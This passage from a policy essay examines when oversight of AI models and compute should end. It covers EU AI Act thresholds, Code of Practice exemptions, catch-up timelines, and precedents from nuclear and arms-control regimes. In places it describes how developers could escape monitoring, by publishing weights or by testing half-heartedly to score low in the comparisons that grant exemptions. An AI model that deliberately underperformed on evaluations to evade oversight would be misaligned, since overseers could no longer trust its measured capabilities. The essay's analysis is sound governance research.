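A company whose model crosses the threshold can contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the company bears the burden of proof. It can't argue that its safety measures have removed the risk, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end when it notifies the company. The company must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially or turn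 out to be wrong, and the Commission can then reverse its decision.

The guidelines also state that "most advanced" does not refer to a fixed level of ability, so older models should fall out of the class as the leading ones improve. The procedure for this is incomplete, though. Under paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 52*, as it stood in July 2026, a company can ask for reassessment only if the Commission designated its model individually. The request must contain objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation. The company must wait at least six months after the designation to ask, and another six months to ask again if the Commission keeps the designation. The Commission "may decide to reassess" but does not have to.

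Article 52 contains no matching right for a model that entered the class by crossing the threshold. Suppose a company trained one of the world's best models with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025. By 2027 the model may be well behind the leaders, but the company could no longer submit arguments with the original notification. It would have to hope the Commission raised the threshold.

The Act's comparison also has a flaw that Commitment 6 avoids. If the leading models are all closed, a model can fall behind them and still be better than anything the public can download, so someone who stole it would gain a great deal. Falling behind is a reason for less scrutiny only when a thief could already get a better model.

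The main ways out of European duties by comparison differ as follows:

| Route | What the model is compared with | What ends | What can bring the duties back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption in Commitment 6 | Any one downloadable model | Security measures under the code | An upgrade that makes the model better than the downloadable one |
| "Similarly safe or safer" | A reference model the company knows well | Some testing and reporting | The reference model losing its status |
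| Accepted challenge under Article 52(2) | The most advanced models at the time | All the extra duties | Changed or misleading facts, or a designation |
| Reassessment under Article 52(5) | The criteria for designation in the Act's Annex XIII | All the extra duties | Presumably a new designation |
| Higher compute threshold | A number | The presumption, for every model below the new line | A designation, or a lower threshold |

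### The threshold that has not moved

The drafters of the safety and security chapter warned in July 2025 that a fixed compute threshold would soon cover far too many models. They had written the chapter assuming it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. The 10²⁵ threshold covered a handful of models when the EU adopted the Act, but they cited estimates that hundreds would cross it within a few years. They wanted the Commission to update the threshold, give companies a quick and reliable way to contest the presumption, and explore measures other than compute.

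Under Article 51, as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, the Commission must amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, including improvements in algorithms and hardware. It can do so without a new law. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025, MLex) reports that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare their own companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision.

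The Commission made reviewing the compute threshold one of its priorities for 2026 and ranked work on the criteria for systemic risk lower, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which summarizes an account of an internal note. In April, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to cross the threshold in the coming months and found that the Commission had still not committed to changing it. As of early December 2026, the threshold appears to have remained at 10²⁵ FLOP, and there seem to be no published reassessments under Article 52(5).

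Raising the compute threshold would remove many models from the class without anyone reviewing them individually. If the Commission moved it to 10²⁶ FLOP, a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be presumed harmless enough to leave, although it would be no less capable than before. Developers are also getting more capability from less compute. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) lists efficiency gains, distillation and reinforcement learning as reasons why compute thresholds are losing their value. This progress makes the threshold too low to single out the leading models and too high to catch models with a given dangerous ability.

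### How long until others catch up

Comparison also bears on treaties that limit training. An old, powerful model would be less worth watching if anyone could build its equal with a permitted training run. The time this takes depends on how fast the compute needed for a given ability falls:

t = ln(C₀ ÷ C₁) ÷ ln r

C₀ is the compute used to train the original model, C₁ is the compute that the imitator may use, and r is the factor by which the requirement falls each year. For a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP and the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in MIRI's draft treaty, C₀/C₁ is 100. If the requirement falls threefold a year, the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, t is 4.61 ÷ 1.10, or about 4.2 years.

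The original run would take about 117 days on 10,000 H100s running at full speed. The imitation, 4.2 years later, would take 28 hours on the same chips.

The result is sensitive to the rate, which researchers can only estimate roughly:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time to match with a tenth of the compute | With a hundredth | With a thousandth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 10 years |
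| Threefold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| Fivefold | 1.4 years | 2.9 years | 4.3 years |
| Tenfold | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |

Figures for the falling price of using finished models would not substitute here, because those prices also depend on the cost of chips, the size of models and competition between sellers.

The calculation assumes that the imitator is limited to far less compute. Without a limit on training, open-weight developers can spend heavily too, and they catch up much sooner. Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper wrote in The Wire China in June 2026 that open models were a few months behind the closed frontier. If the gap were six months and a company released a better model every six months, Commitment 6 would protect only its newest one or two models at any time.

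Under a treaty, the 4.2 years are a warning as much as an end date for monitoring, because a permitted run could by then produce what only a forbidden run could before. Governments could then stop monitoring the old model, or lower the limit so that nobody may build its equal. If the old model was dangerous enough to justify a treaty, lowering the limit makes more sense. If the MIRI draft's restrictions on algorithm research worked, r would stay close to 1 and the old model would never become redundant.

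### Publishing as an escape

The most obvious objection to ending protection when a model's weights are published is that it rewards developers for publishing them, which is the riskiest thing they can do. Guarding weights is expensive, and publishing them ends that expense.

Providers of open-source models with systemic risk keep all their obligations under the EU AI Act, according to the Commission's FAQ, although weaker open-source models are exempt from some of the paperwork. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice may release a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, and their safety measures must suit the way they release it. For them, publishing a model ends only the duty to prevent its theft, because anyone can already get a copy.

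However, the remaining duties are less useful than they look. A company that finds a serious flaw in a closed model can filter requests or withdraw the model. It can take a published model off its own website, but it can't recall the copies. Under the code, a company's monitoring of a model on the market lasts until the company retires it, but a published model can remain in use long after that.

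An international agreement would need a stricter rule. If publication ended monitoring, a government caught secretly training a forbidden model could close the case by putting the weights on the internet. Nuclear safeguards can end on material irretrievably lost to the environment, but scattered plutonium is useless to almost everyone, while every copy of a published model still works. An agreement could stop monitoring the original copy once that became pointless, but still treat the release as a violation. It could also require consent before anyone published a model above a certain capability level.

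### The same score with different dangers

Two models can do equally well on general tests but differ in what they could help someone do. O'Brien and colleagues filtered material about biological threats out of a model's training data. If a model filtered this way scored higher on general tests than a company's unfiltered model, the company might conclude that the unfiltered model was inferior and needed no protection, even if that model could give more help with a biological attack.

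Suppose a closed model and two downloadable ones get these scores out of 100, with higher scores meaning greater ability:

| Model | General ability | Biological weapons knowledge | Cyberattack skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| Downloadable A | 85 | 30 | 55 |
| Downloadable B | 70 | 65 | 35 |

If "capabilities" in Commitment 6 means general ability, model A is enough to exempt the closed model, even though A has half as much knowledge of biological weapons. If it means every dangerous ability, neither A nor B is enough on its own. But a criminal can download both, and in each column at least one of them beats the closed model. If the test is what a thief would gain, the closed model offers something new only for a project that needs several abilities in one system.

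The "similarly safe or safer" rule handles this better, because it requires tests of each danger and a safety margin. Commitment 6 would be more defensible with the same requirement. The tests should also reflect what a thief could do with the weights. Loke and Casper note that researchers with little computing power have improved open models and adapted them for harmful uses, for example in biology and hacking. A fair test would therefore compare the closed model without its safety training to the downloadable model after modifications that take little computing power. This would sometimes make the downloadable model look stronger, and so end protection sooner.

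A model's size also matters. A downloadable model with a trillion parameters takes up one terabyte, so just holding it in memory requires at least 13 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. A slightly weaker closed model that fits on a single chip would count as inferior under the wording of Commitment 6, but many more people could run it.

Companies normally want their models to score high, but one seeking the exemption would want a low score and could get it by testing half-heartedly. The code requires serious efforts to bring out a model's full abilities during risk evaluations, but it doesn't expressly apply that requirement to the comparison in Commitment 6.

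### One company's release, everyone's exemption

Because a single downloadable model is enough, the least cautious capable developer in the world can end the case for guarding many other companies' models. That developer may be outside the code, and may even have relied on those closed models. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, a Bloomberg report, describes one such accusation. In July 2026 a White House official, Michael Kratsios, accused the Chinese company Moonshot, which had just released the open-weight model Kimi K3, of improperly extracting data from American models through distillation. If the accusation is right, a company could lose the reason to protect its model partly because another company had copied its abilities.

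This is unfair, but guarding the weaker model would not undo the release. Published weights can't be recalled, so a closed model that is worse than a public one in every respect that matters will stay worse unless its owner improves it. This makes the comparison more stable than the spent fuel standard, which weakens as the fuel's radiation fades. If the owner does improve the model, the new version needs protection from the moment training produces it.

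Governments can still find out how dangerous the public models are, but the American approach to this is unclear. At a closed-door meeting on August 4, 2026, the White House told leading American companies that its new testing framework would not cover open-weight models from their Chinese rivals, according to unnamed people quoted in the Bloomberg report. The framework was voluntary and unpublished. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory reviews of both open and closed models. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, stressed the value of open-source AI and warned that a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours.

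The reported American plan would leave open-weight models untested, however capable they were. In Europe, by contrast, weaker closed models can be exempt from security measures when a strong open-weight model is available, but the open-weight model remains subject to the Act.

Testing open-weight models would be comparatively easy. Loke and Casper point out that researchers anywhere can inspect them without trusting their developers, and that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has already tested models from DeepSeek. Any rule that ends monitoring of closed models by comparing them with open-weight ones depends on such tests. If governments don't run them, much of the evidence about how capable the open-weight models are will come from companies that want an exemption.

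## Who decides that monitoring may end?

The decision to end monitoring can be made by the monitored party, the monitor, the parties to an agreement together, or a council of many states by vote. If the companies that want an exemption also supply much of the evidence for it, someone else may need to judge that evidence. Who decides matters most when people disagree, because the outcome then depends on who may refuse and what happens if nobody acts.

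### When one side decides

Letting the monitored party decide takes little time or money. Under the European code of practice, companies judge for themselves whether a better model than their own is available for download. The weakness is that the monitored party benefits from deciding that monitoring may end.

The United States and Russia signed an agreement on civilian nuclear trade in 2008 that sets conditions for ending controls on transferred material but does not name anyone to judge whether they are met. The controls outlive the agreement unless the material is no longer usable for relevant nuclear activities or has become practicably irrecoverable. These conditions are close to the IAEA's own criteria. National Academies Press' *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* reprints the text.

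Suppose a Russian plant set American-supplied uranium in cement and Moscow concluded the uranium was irrecoverable. Washington could ask for the status of the inventory, notice the uranium was missing from it, and object. The agreement then provides for consultations or negotiations. The United States could also suspend cooperation, but the uranium would be in Russia, so in practice Moscow's view would probably prevail.

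Russia and the United States are among the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as having nuclear weapons, and these states choose which of their facilities the IAEA may inspect. The 2008 US-Russia agreement doesn't require transferred material to be at one of those facilities. That is an awkward precedent for AI, since a US-China agreement would also be between governments that are used to choosing what outsiders may see.

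When the monitor decides, the monitored party usually has to ask first. *Termination from IAEA safeguards* (2018), section 75.28 of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulations, says the IAEA may end safeguards on material that meets its criteria "Upon request of the U.S. Government". A company that owns the material has to persuade the government to ask, and the IAEA may still refuse, so either the government or the IAEA can keep the material under safeguards by doing nothing. Similarly, the European Commission may reassess an AI model's classification when the provider asks, but it doesn't have to.

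The US government has already ended one weak form of its own AI monitoring without needing anyone else's agreement. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies training models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Owners of clusters able to perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second, roughly 100,000 H100s, also had to report the clusters' location and computing power. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, which ended the reporting duty without anyone having to find that the clusters were harmless or the models obsolete.

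It is normal for a new president to drop a domestic reporting rule that an earlier one imposed by order. That would be a serious problem in a treaty, because another government would also be relying on the reports, and it would get little lasting assurance from a rival that could stop reporting whenever it liked. A later president who wanted to restore the reports would also have a gap in the record.

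In June 2026 Commerce again acted quickly on its own authority. On June 12 it imposed an export licence requirement on Anthropic's two most advanced models, forcing the company to withdraw them, and on June 30 it lifted the requirement by letter. The requirement controlled who could receive the models and was not a form of monitoring.

The episode still shows how quickly a single department can impose and remove a restriction. An October 2026 Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, treats the result as licensing in practice, although the June executive order on AI disclaimed any licensing requirement. A company in Anthropic's position also has to consider that a department able to lift a requirement by letter may be able to reinstate it just as easily.

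### When both sides must agree

American law requires a framework agreement with another country before companies can export reactors or reactor fuel to it. These are called section 123 agreements, after a section of the Atomic Energy Act. One of the nine conditions for these agreements is that safeguards on transferred material and equipment continue in perpetuity, according to *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, a primer for Congress (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026). The statute, in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* title, is slightly narrower, requiring safeguards for as long as the partner has jurisdiction or control over the items, even if the agreement is "terminated or suspended for any reason".

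Negotiators then have to specify when the rules stop applying to an item. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement for Cooperation in Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Energy* (2018), between the United States and Britain, entered into force at the end of 2020 for 30 years, but its rules on storage, resale, reprocessing, security, peaceful use and safeguards can last much longer. They apply while the items remain in either country, or "until such time as the Parties agree in writing" that the material is unusable or irrecoverable. A finding that the parties make together in this way is called a joint determination.

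An annexed minute sets different tests for different things:

| Item | What both governments must agree in writing |
|---|---|
| Nuclear material | That it is no longer usable for relevant nuclear activities, taking into account any IAEA determination, or simply that it may leave |
| Reactors, components, and materials such as heavy water | That the item may leave. The minute sets no further test |
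| Enrichment and reprocessing plants, their essential parts, and unpublished know-how for building them | That another agreement, which the supplier has joined, will cover the item |

Items also leave the agreement if a government properly transfers them abroad and no longer controls them.

An IAEA determination is evidence for the US and British governments but doesn't bind them. If the agency ended safeguards on a batch of British waste, the United States could still hold Britain to the bilateral rules.

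Know-how, in the last row of the table, is the closest nuclear counterpart to model weights because it is information that people can copy. The minute has no equivalent of consumption or dilution for know-how. But its definition covers only information outside the public domain, so publishing know-how would apparently remove it from the agreement. The developer of an AI model could escape monitoring in the same awkward way, by publishing the weights.

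If Britain asked to release some material and the United States refused, the obligations would continue. The two governments would have to discuss the dispute promptly, but it would go to mediation or arbitration only if both agreed. Allies can accept this, partly because the rules are reciprocal and each may sometimes be the one asking. The United States and China would have less reason to agree to each other's requests.

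Even so, joint determination appeals strongly to rivals because neither has to trust the other's judgement, or a third party's. A government that suspects its rival of faking the destruction of chips can withhold its agreement until it has seen enough evidence. Scher and colleagues want parties to be able to verify compliance "to their satisfaction", and a veto over termination would extend that principle to the end of monitoring. But a government can also claim to be unsatisfied for reasons unrelated to the evidence, such as wanting a trade concession or wanting to keep inspectors in a competitor's data centers.

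### What a default is worth

The value of a veto depends on the default rule, which determines what happens if the parties can't agree. Suppose country A wants to end monitoring of an old data center. The monitoring costs A $10 million a year in downtime, escorts and exposed secrets. It reassures country B, which values it at $4 million a year. Ending it would save A more than B would lose.

If monitoring continues unless both agree to end it, B can demand something for its consent. B needs at least $4 million a year to be no worse off, and A would pay up to $10 million. If they split the difference, A pays $7 million. If monitoring lapses unless both agree to continue it, B would have to offer A at least $10 million to keep it. That is more than B thinks it is worth, so the monitoring ends and A pays nothing. The table adds a case in which B values the monitoring more highly:

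| Yearly value of monitoring to B | Monitoring continues by default | Monitoring lapses by default |
|---|---|---|
| $4 million | It ends, and A pays B $7 million | It ends, and nobody pays |
| $15 million | It continues, and nobody pays | It continues, and B pays A $12.5 million |

In both cases the default changes who pays but not whether monitoring continues. Real governments would more likely make a concession on chip exports or in some other negotiation than pay money.

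This result depends on each side knowing the other's figures. Suppose B still values monitoring at $4 million but can't tell whether it costs A $5 million or $12 million, thinks both equally likely, and can make only one demand. A would always accept a demand of $5 million, leaving B $1 million better off. A would accept a demand of $12 million only half the time, but B would then be $8 million better off, an average gain of $4 million. B would therefore demand $12 million, and half the time A would refuse and monitoring would continue, even though both could have gained from ending it.

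If monitoring lapsed by default, A would have the same reason to hold out for too much, and useful monitoring might end. Monitoring that goes on too long wastes money and exposes secrets, but the parties can stop it later. A lapse breaks continuity of knowledge, which inspectors may never restore for a file that anyone can copy. A lapse is therefore the worse error, and the American statute reflects this by making continuation the default for nuclear exports.

 

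Other texts give silence different meanings, depending on the question:

| Text and question | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|
| US-British agreement: is this material irrecoverable? | The obligations continue |
| US-British agreement: may this site be added to the list that can store plutonium? | The change counts as acknowledged after 30 days |
| If Anyone Builds It: is this broken chip gone? | It counts as a working chip |
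| If Anyone Builds It: may this training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP start? | It may start after 30 days, unless the inspectorate extends its review |
| If Anyone Builds It: should an emergency change to a threshold stay? | The change lapses after 30 days |

Most of these defaults make sense. If no one responds, a training run may start, because inspectors can still monitor it and order a pause. But a chip reported as broken stays under monitoring, because it might still work and inspectors would lose sight of it if it were released.

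Under the emergency rule, by contrast, an urgent expansion of monitoring lapses unless the council approves it within 30 days. If the inspectorate's Director-General urgently lowered the size of cluster that needs monitoring from 16 H100-equivalents to eight, and the council didn't approve the change in time, clusters between the two sizes would no longer be monitored. The rule stops one official from expanding the regime permanently, but a deadlocked council could end monitoring that was badly needed.

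Defaults matter just as much inside a government. Kerr and Nikitin explain that a section 123 agreement that meets all the statutory conditions may take effect after a 60-day congressional review unless a resolution against it becomes law. If the president has exempted the agreement from a condition, it can't take effect unless a resolution in favor becomes law within the 60 days. Since a president could veto a resolution against an agreement, opponents would probably need two-thirds of both houses to block an ordinary agreement, but they would only need to prevent a majority in one house to block an exempted one.

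### A vote by fifteen states

The version of MIRI's treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website has an Executive Council of 15 members. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats, and elected states would hold the other ten for two-year terms. Each member would have one vote, and none would have a veto.

The council would leave decisions about individual chips and closed factories to the inspectorate. It would influence when monitoring ends mainly by setting the thresholds. By raising the minimum size at which a cluster needs monitoring, it could end monitoring of thousands of clusters at once.

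The voting rules are oddly loose, because raising the training limit for everyone takes fewer votes than granting an exception for one large training run, such as a medical model. The exception needs a two-thirds majority, or ten votes if all 15 members take part. Raising the limit needs only a simple majority, or eight votes, once the inspectorate's staff have proposed it. If only ten members attend, which is the minimum, six votes are enough to raise it.

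The advantage of a large council over two governments that must both agree is that it can judge requests more accurately. Suppose each government, judging independently, would approve 80% of sound requests and 30% of unsound ones. The two governments would both approve 64% of sound requests and 9% of unsound ones. A council of 15 governments deciding by majority would approve over 99% of sound requests and about 5% of unsound ones.

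Governments don't judge independently. Allies vote together, and most members would rely on the same technical report, so 15 votes might reflect only two or three separate judgements. Many members would also own few AI chips and bear little of the cost of monitoring them.

The United States and China would have two votes between them, so the council could relax monitoring of American clusters over China's objection. The vote might not settle much, because the same draft lets any party take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks and military strikes on AI hardware, if it has credible evidence of a serious violation and considers them necessary as a last resort. The council reviews these actions but doesn't have to approve them in advance. If China were outvoted, its inspectors would no longer be able to see the clusters, but it would keep the option of attacking them, which is dangerous.

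Scher and colleagues start with a council of two, the United States and China, partly because an agreement is easier to modify when fewer parties have to consent. With two members, a majority means both of them, so majority voting amounts to joint determination. If a third state joined, majority voting would allow the United States or China to be outvoted for the first time, while a unanimity rule would give all three states a veto. Both founders would have reason to settle the voting rule before admitting anyone.

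### Getting past a refusal

Parties can avoid many disputes by consenting in advance. In August 1978 Japan asked the United States to approve a shipment of spent fuel to Britain for reprocessing, the first request under a new American procedure. The two governments continued with similar arrangements until 1988, when a revised agreement gave Japan advance consent for 30 years of such transfers to Europe. An AI agreement could likewise release from monitoring any chip that inspectors had watched go through an approved shredder, with its serial number on record. Governments would then negotiate only over the harder cases, such as retired models.

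They can also restrict the reasons for refusing. Under the US-British text published by the Foreign and Commonwealth Office, each government keeps a list of countries to which the other may pass on nuclear items. Neither may remove a country from the list to gain a commercial advantage or to hamper the other's peaceful nuclear program. A similar clause would be useful for AI, where the monitored company often competes with companies in the country that wants it monitored. Motives are hard to prove, but requiring governments to give written reasons would make a purely commercial refusal harder to defend.

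Deadlines help only if delay has a consequence. The 30-day limit for approving training runs in the If Anyone Builds It draft is weak because the inspectorate may extend it as often as it likes, although states can appeal against excessive delay. For requests to end monitoring, a missed deadline could send the case to a panel instead of releasing the item. The party seeking release would get a decision, and a dangerous chip would stay monitored in the meantime.

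A neutral panel would be most useful for questions of fact. Inspectors from several countries could check whether a particular chip was shredded, so governments might accept a binding ruling on it. Judging whether an old model is still dangerous depends on tests, on what other models can do, and on how much risk a government will tolerate. On that question, governments would probably take a panel's opinion into account but not be bound by it, as with an IAEA determination under the US-British agreement.

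States can also obstruct the choice of the panel's experts. In the If Anyone Builds It draft, both the inspected state and the state that asked for a special inspection must approve the inspectors, and the inspectorate keeps lists of approved people to avoid delay. The US-British agreement allows monitoring to continue if safeguards by the IAEA, the neutral monitor, stop operating. Either government may then send its own inspectors to the other, which can't unreasonably refuse them. These rights are suspended only when both governments agree in writing that an alternative IAEA arrangement is adequate.

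Compulsory arbitration would remove the veto, which is presumably why Washington and London made arbitration optional. A milder remedy is to make a government pay if it refuses to end monitoring. Under the US-British agreement, a government that uses its right to demand the return of nuclear items must pay their fair market value. Similarly, a government that insisted on monitoring after a panel had found the termination criterion met could be required to pay the other side's costs. In the earlier example, B would have to pay A $10 million a year, so it would give up monitoring that it valued at $4 million but keep monitoring that it valued at $15 million. Neither side would have to guess the other's figures. A would have a reason to exaggerate its costs, so the panel would have to audit them.

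### Monitors with a reason to continue

A neutral body may still have an interest in continuing its own work. The If Anyone Builds It draft proposes an inspectorate funded mainly by contributions from member states, with separate divisions for tracking chips, checking how people use them and controlling research. If there were less to monitor, the inspectorate would need fewer staff and less money.

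Fear of blame probably does more than concern for budgets to make an agency monitor sites for too long. Suppose that ending monitoring at a site would save $10 million a year but cause $10 billion of harm if the site were hiding a forbidden project. Someone who weighed both would end monitoring once the yearly chance of a hidden project fell below one in 1,000. An agency that would take all the blame for a mistake, but felt only a tenth of the cost of continuing, would wait until the chance fell below one in 10,000. Even honest staff could therefore keep monitoring sites that they should release.

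The bias can also run toward less monitoring. The draft bases contributions on the UN's scale, under which the largest economies pay most, so the states with the most chips to monitor would also be the main funders and could press the inspectorate to do less. The end of American compute reporting shows that a monitor may see its own monitoring as a burden.

The agency would have less interest in prolonging monitoring if the decision to end it were made by different staff from those who run the inspections, or if its budget didn't depend on the number of sites it monitors. Owners also need a way to complain. The draft lets states appeal when the inspectorate takes too long to approve a training run, but its articles on destroyed chips and closed factories contain no such appeal and no deadline. A state could use the general dispute procedure, which is mainly designed for complaints about other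 states. A company that had dismantled its factory as instructed would have to persuade its government to use that procedure, and could meanwhile wait indefinitely for the inspectorate to declare itself satisfied.

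## Should a whole monitoring regime end on a set date or when a condition is met?

A government that admits inspectors without knowing when they will leave may have admitted them for good. Negotiators often deal with this through a sunset clause, which ends an obligation on a set date. They can also tie the end to a condition, such as the destruction of the last missile. In practice, many regimes end instead when governments vote to close them or one party stops cooperating.

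No international AI monitoring regime exists, so the evidence on how such regimes end comes from weapons.

| Regime | How monitoring was meant to end | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty inspections, from 1988 | On a date, 13 years after entry into force | On that date, in 2001 |
| UN weapons inspections in Iraq, from 1991 | When Iraq had disarmed, with longer-term monitoring to follow | By a Security Council vote in 2007, four years after the last inspection |
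| Iran nuclear deal, from 2016 | On several dates, up to 25 years away | Mostly by Iran's refusal, from 2021 |
| New START, from 2011 | On a date, which the parties could postpone once | Inspections stopped in 2020, and the treaty expired in 2026 |

### Missiles: a date set well after the job was done

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty combined a permanent ban with temporary inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union gave up all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, the treaty entered into force on June 1, 1988, and was meant to eliminate every declared missile within three years. The right to inspect continued for ten years after that three-year period.

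Article XI of the INF Treaty, reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *INF Treaty Text*, reduced routine inspections in stages. Each side could make 20 visits a year to missile bases and support sites for three years, then 15 a year for five years, then 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in all. Inspectors also checked the original inventories and watched the missiles being destroyed, and the Acronym Institute puts the total for both sides at 1,391 inspections.

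Inspectors also kept a permanent watch at the gates of one missile plant in each country. For this monitoring, the treaty set both an end date and a condition for ending sooner. If neither side assembled a certain kind of ballistic missile for 12 months in a row, the right to watch the gates would lapse, though it would revive if assembly started again. The right never lapsed early, and inspectors were still at both plants in May 2001.

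Inspections under the INF Treaty ended on May 31, 2001, as planned, and the United States and Russia lost routine access to each other's former missile sites. The treaty's missile ban had no end date, however, and Article XII still forbade either side to interfere with the other's satellites or hide missiles from them. A US team also stayed at the Russian plant in Votkinsk under START, a separate treaty on long-range weapons, according to Arms Control Association's *Officials Mark End of INF Treaty Inspections* (2001). The team remained there until START expired in December 2009.

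Russia later broke the INF Treaty's ban. A senior US official disclosed in a 2016 interview that Russia had first tested a prohibited cruise missile in 2008, according to New Paradigms Forum's *The INF Treaty's Two Ghosts*. The United States publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty in 2014 and left it on August 2, 2019.

The text of Article XI makes it doubtful that the inspections ended too early. Routine visits covered only sites that the two sides had listed, and gate monitoring covered only plants that assembled ballistic missiles. Russia's new weapon was a cruise missile, so inspectors could have kept visiting for another decade without going near it.

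### Iraq: a task that nobody could prove complete

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council sent inspectors to find and destroy Iraq's chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs and its longer-range missiles. The mandate had no end date. Iraq hid its production of biological weapons until 1995, so a three-year limit would have ended the mandate before the inspectors exposed it.

The inspectors left in 1998, returned in November 2002, and carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites before withdrawing in March 2003, days before the American-led invasion. They found no evidence that Iraq had resumed its programs. Afterward, they returned only for a few IAEA visits to check remaining nuclear material.

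On June 29, 2007, the UN Security Council ended its weapons inspectors' mandate in Iraq by 14 votes to none, with Russia abstaining. It had a letter from the United States and Britain, which had invaded the country and then searched it, and a request from the new Iraqi government, but no finding from its own inspectors that the job was done. The United Nations' *Security Council Terminates Weapons Inspectors’ Mandate in Iraq by Vote of 14-0-1* (2007) includes the full text of Resolution 1762 and a record of the debate.

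Demetrius Perricos, the head of the inspectorate, told the Council that it would have to decide whether to accept a "residue of uncertainty". He had lost track of more than 7,900 pieces of equipment with both civilian and military uses, and of 326 missile engines. Someone had broken into the sealed chemical weapons site at Muthanna. He also couldn't rule out that Iraqis still had the blueprints. Russia abstained because the inspectors had not certified that the file should be closed. South Africa voted in favor but said that a UN assessment should have come first.

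Iraq's own monitoring directorate took over from UNMOVIC, and the Security Council invited the government to report on its progress within a year. Arms Control Association's *Security Council Ends UNMOVIC* found that no comparable international monitoring replaced the inspectors, and no inspection regime covered Iraqi missiles or biological work. Iraq joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2009, which brought inspectors back to its chemical industry.

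The decision was probably right, although it was political and interested parties supplied the evidence. Searches after the invasion found no significant stockpiles. A rule requiring inspectors to resolve every open question would have extended the mandate indefinitely, since Perricos said that some questions had no answer.

### Iran: a schedule of dates

The nuclear deal that Iran reached with six powers in July 2015 had the most elaborate timetable of the four. The deal itself and Security Council Resolution 2231, which endorsed it, set a different end for each duty:

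| Provision | When it would end |
|---|---|
| UN restrictions on Iranian missile activity | After eight years, or sooner if the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material in Iran was in peaceful use |
| Resolution 2231, including a fast way to restore older UN sanctions | October 18, 2025, unless those sanctions had already returned |
| Limits on uranium enrichment and stockpiles | After 15 years |
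| Monitoring of key centrifuge parts | After 20 years |
| Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | After 25 years |
| Ordinary IAEA safeguards | No end date |

This order was sensible because some of the monitoring would outlast the limits, and the monitoring would last longest for raw materials, which a secret program would need first.

Few of the later end dates in the Iran nuclear deal ever mattered. The United States left the deal in May 2018. Iran stopped the deal's extra monitoring in February 2021 and removed the IAEA's additional cameras in June 2022. The IAEA then reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's centrifuges and ore concentrate and could not restore it. Monitoring of centrifuge parts was supposed to last 20 years but lasted about five. Ordinary safeguards continued until Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran then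 suspended cooperation, and the agency lost track of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%.

The resolution's end date then came into dispute. Under Resolution 2231, a party to the deal could complain that Iran was not keeping to it, and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them off. France, Germany and Britain complained on August 28, 2025, seven weeks before their right to do so expired. A resolution to keep the sanctions off and a proposal from Russia and China to postpone the deadline by six months each got four of the nine votes needed.

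The Europeans held that the sanctions returned on September 28, so the resolution did not lapse in October. Its ninth paragraph cancels the expiry if the sanctions return. Iran, Russia and China replied that the Europeans' complaint was void because the Europeans had broken the deal themselves and skipped its dispute procedure. On October 18 the three governments declared the resolution over. Both sides agreed on the expiry date but disagreed about whether the condition attached to it had been met.

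### New START: monitoring that ended before the treaty

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. It took effect in February 2011 for ten years and allowed one extension of up to five years. The two governments used the full extension in 2021, so the treaty could not be extended again in 2026.

By then, no inspections had taken place since 2020, when the pandemic stopped them, according to Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023 and stopped exchanging data. As a result, according to Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, in January 2025 the State Department could say only that Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and might have exceeded it by a small number. Satellite images can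 show how many missile silos there are, but generally only inspectors can see how many warheads a missile carries.

New START expired on February 5, 2026, and no binding limit replaced it. Russia had offered to observe the treaty's warhead and missile limits for another year, but Washington never formally answered, according to Liang (2026) in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. Russia now says it will keep to the limits as long as the United States does. RFE/RL's *New START* reports that a State Department official denied that any informal agreement exists. The American, Chinese and Russian leaders discussed nuclear arms in Shenzhen on November 19 but promised only further dialogue (Kang, *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control*).

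Even a well-designed regime may not be able to rely on its own timetable. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 on the strength of their verification. The top four were START (59), New START (57), the INF Treaty (54) and the Iran deal (49), and none of them still operates. The Antarctic Treaty, the Seabed Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention all scored below 20, and all three remain in force. This is probably because rivals demand strong verification when the stakes between them are high, and those are also the relationships that break down. Strong verification itself probably doesn't shorten a treaty's life.

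### An AI treaty with no end date

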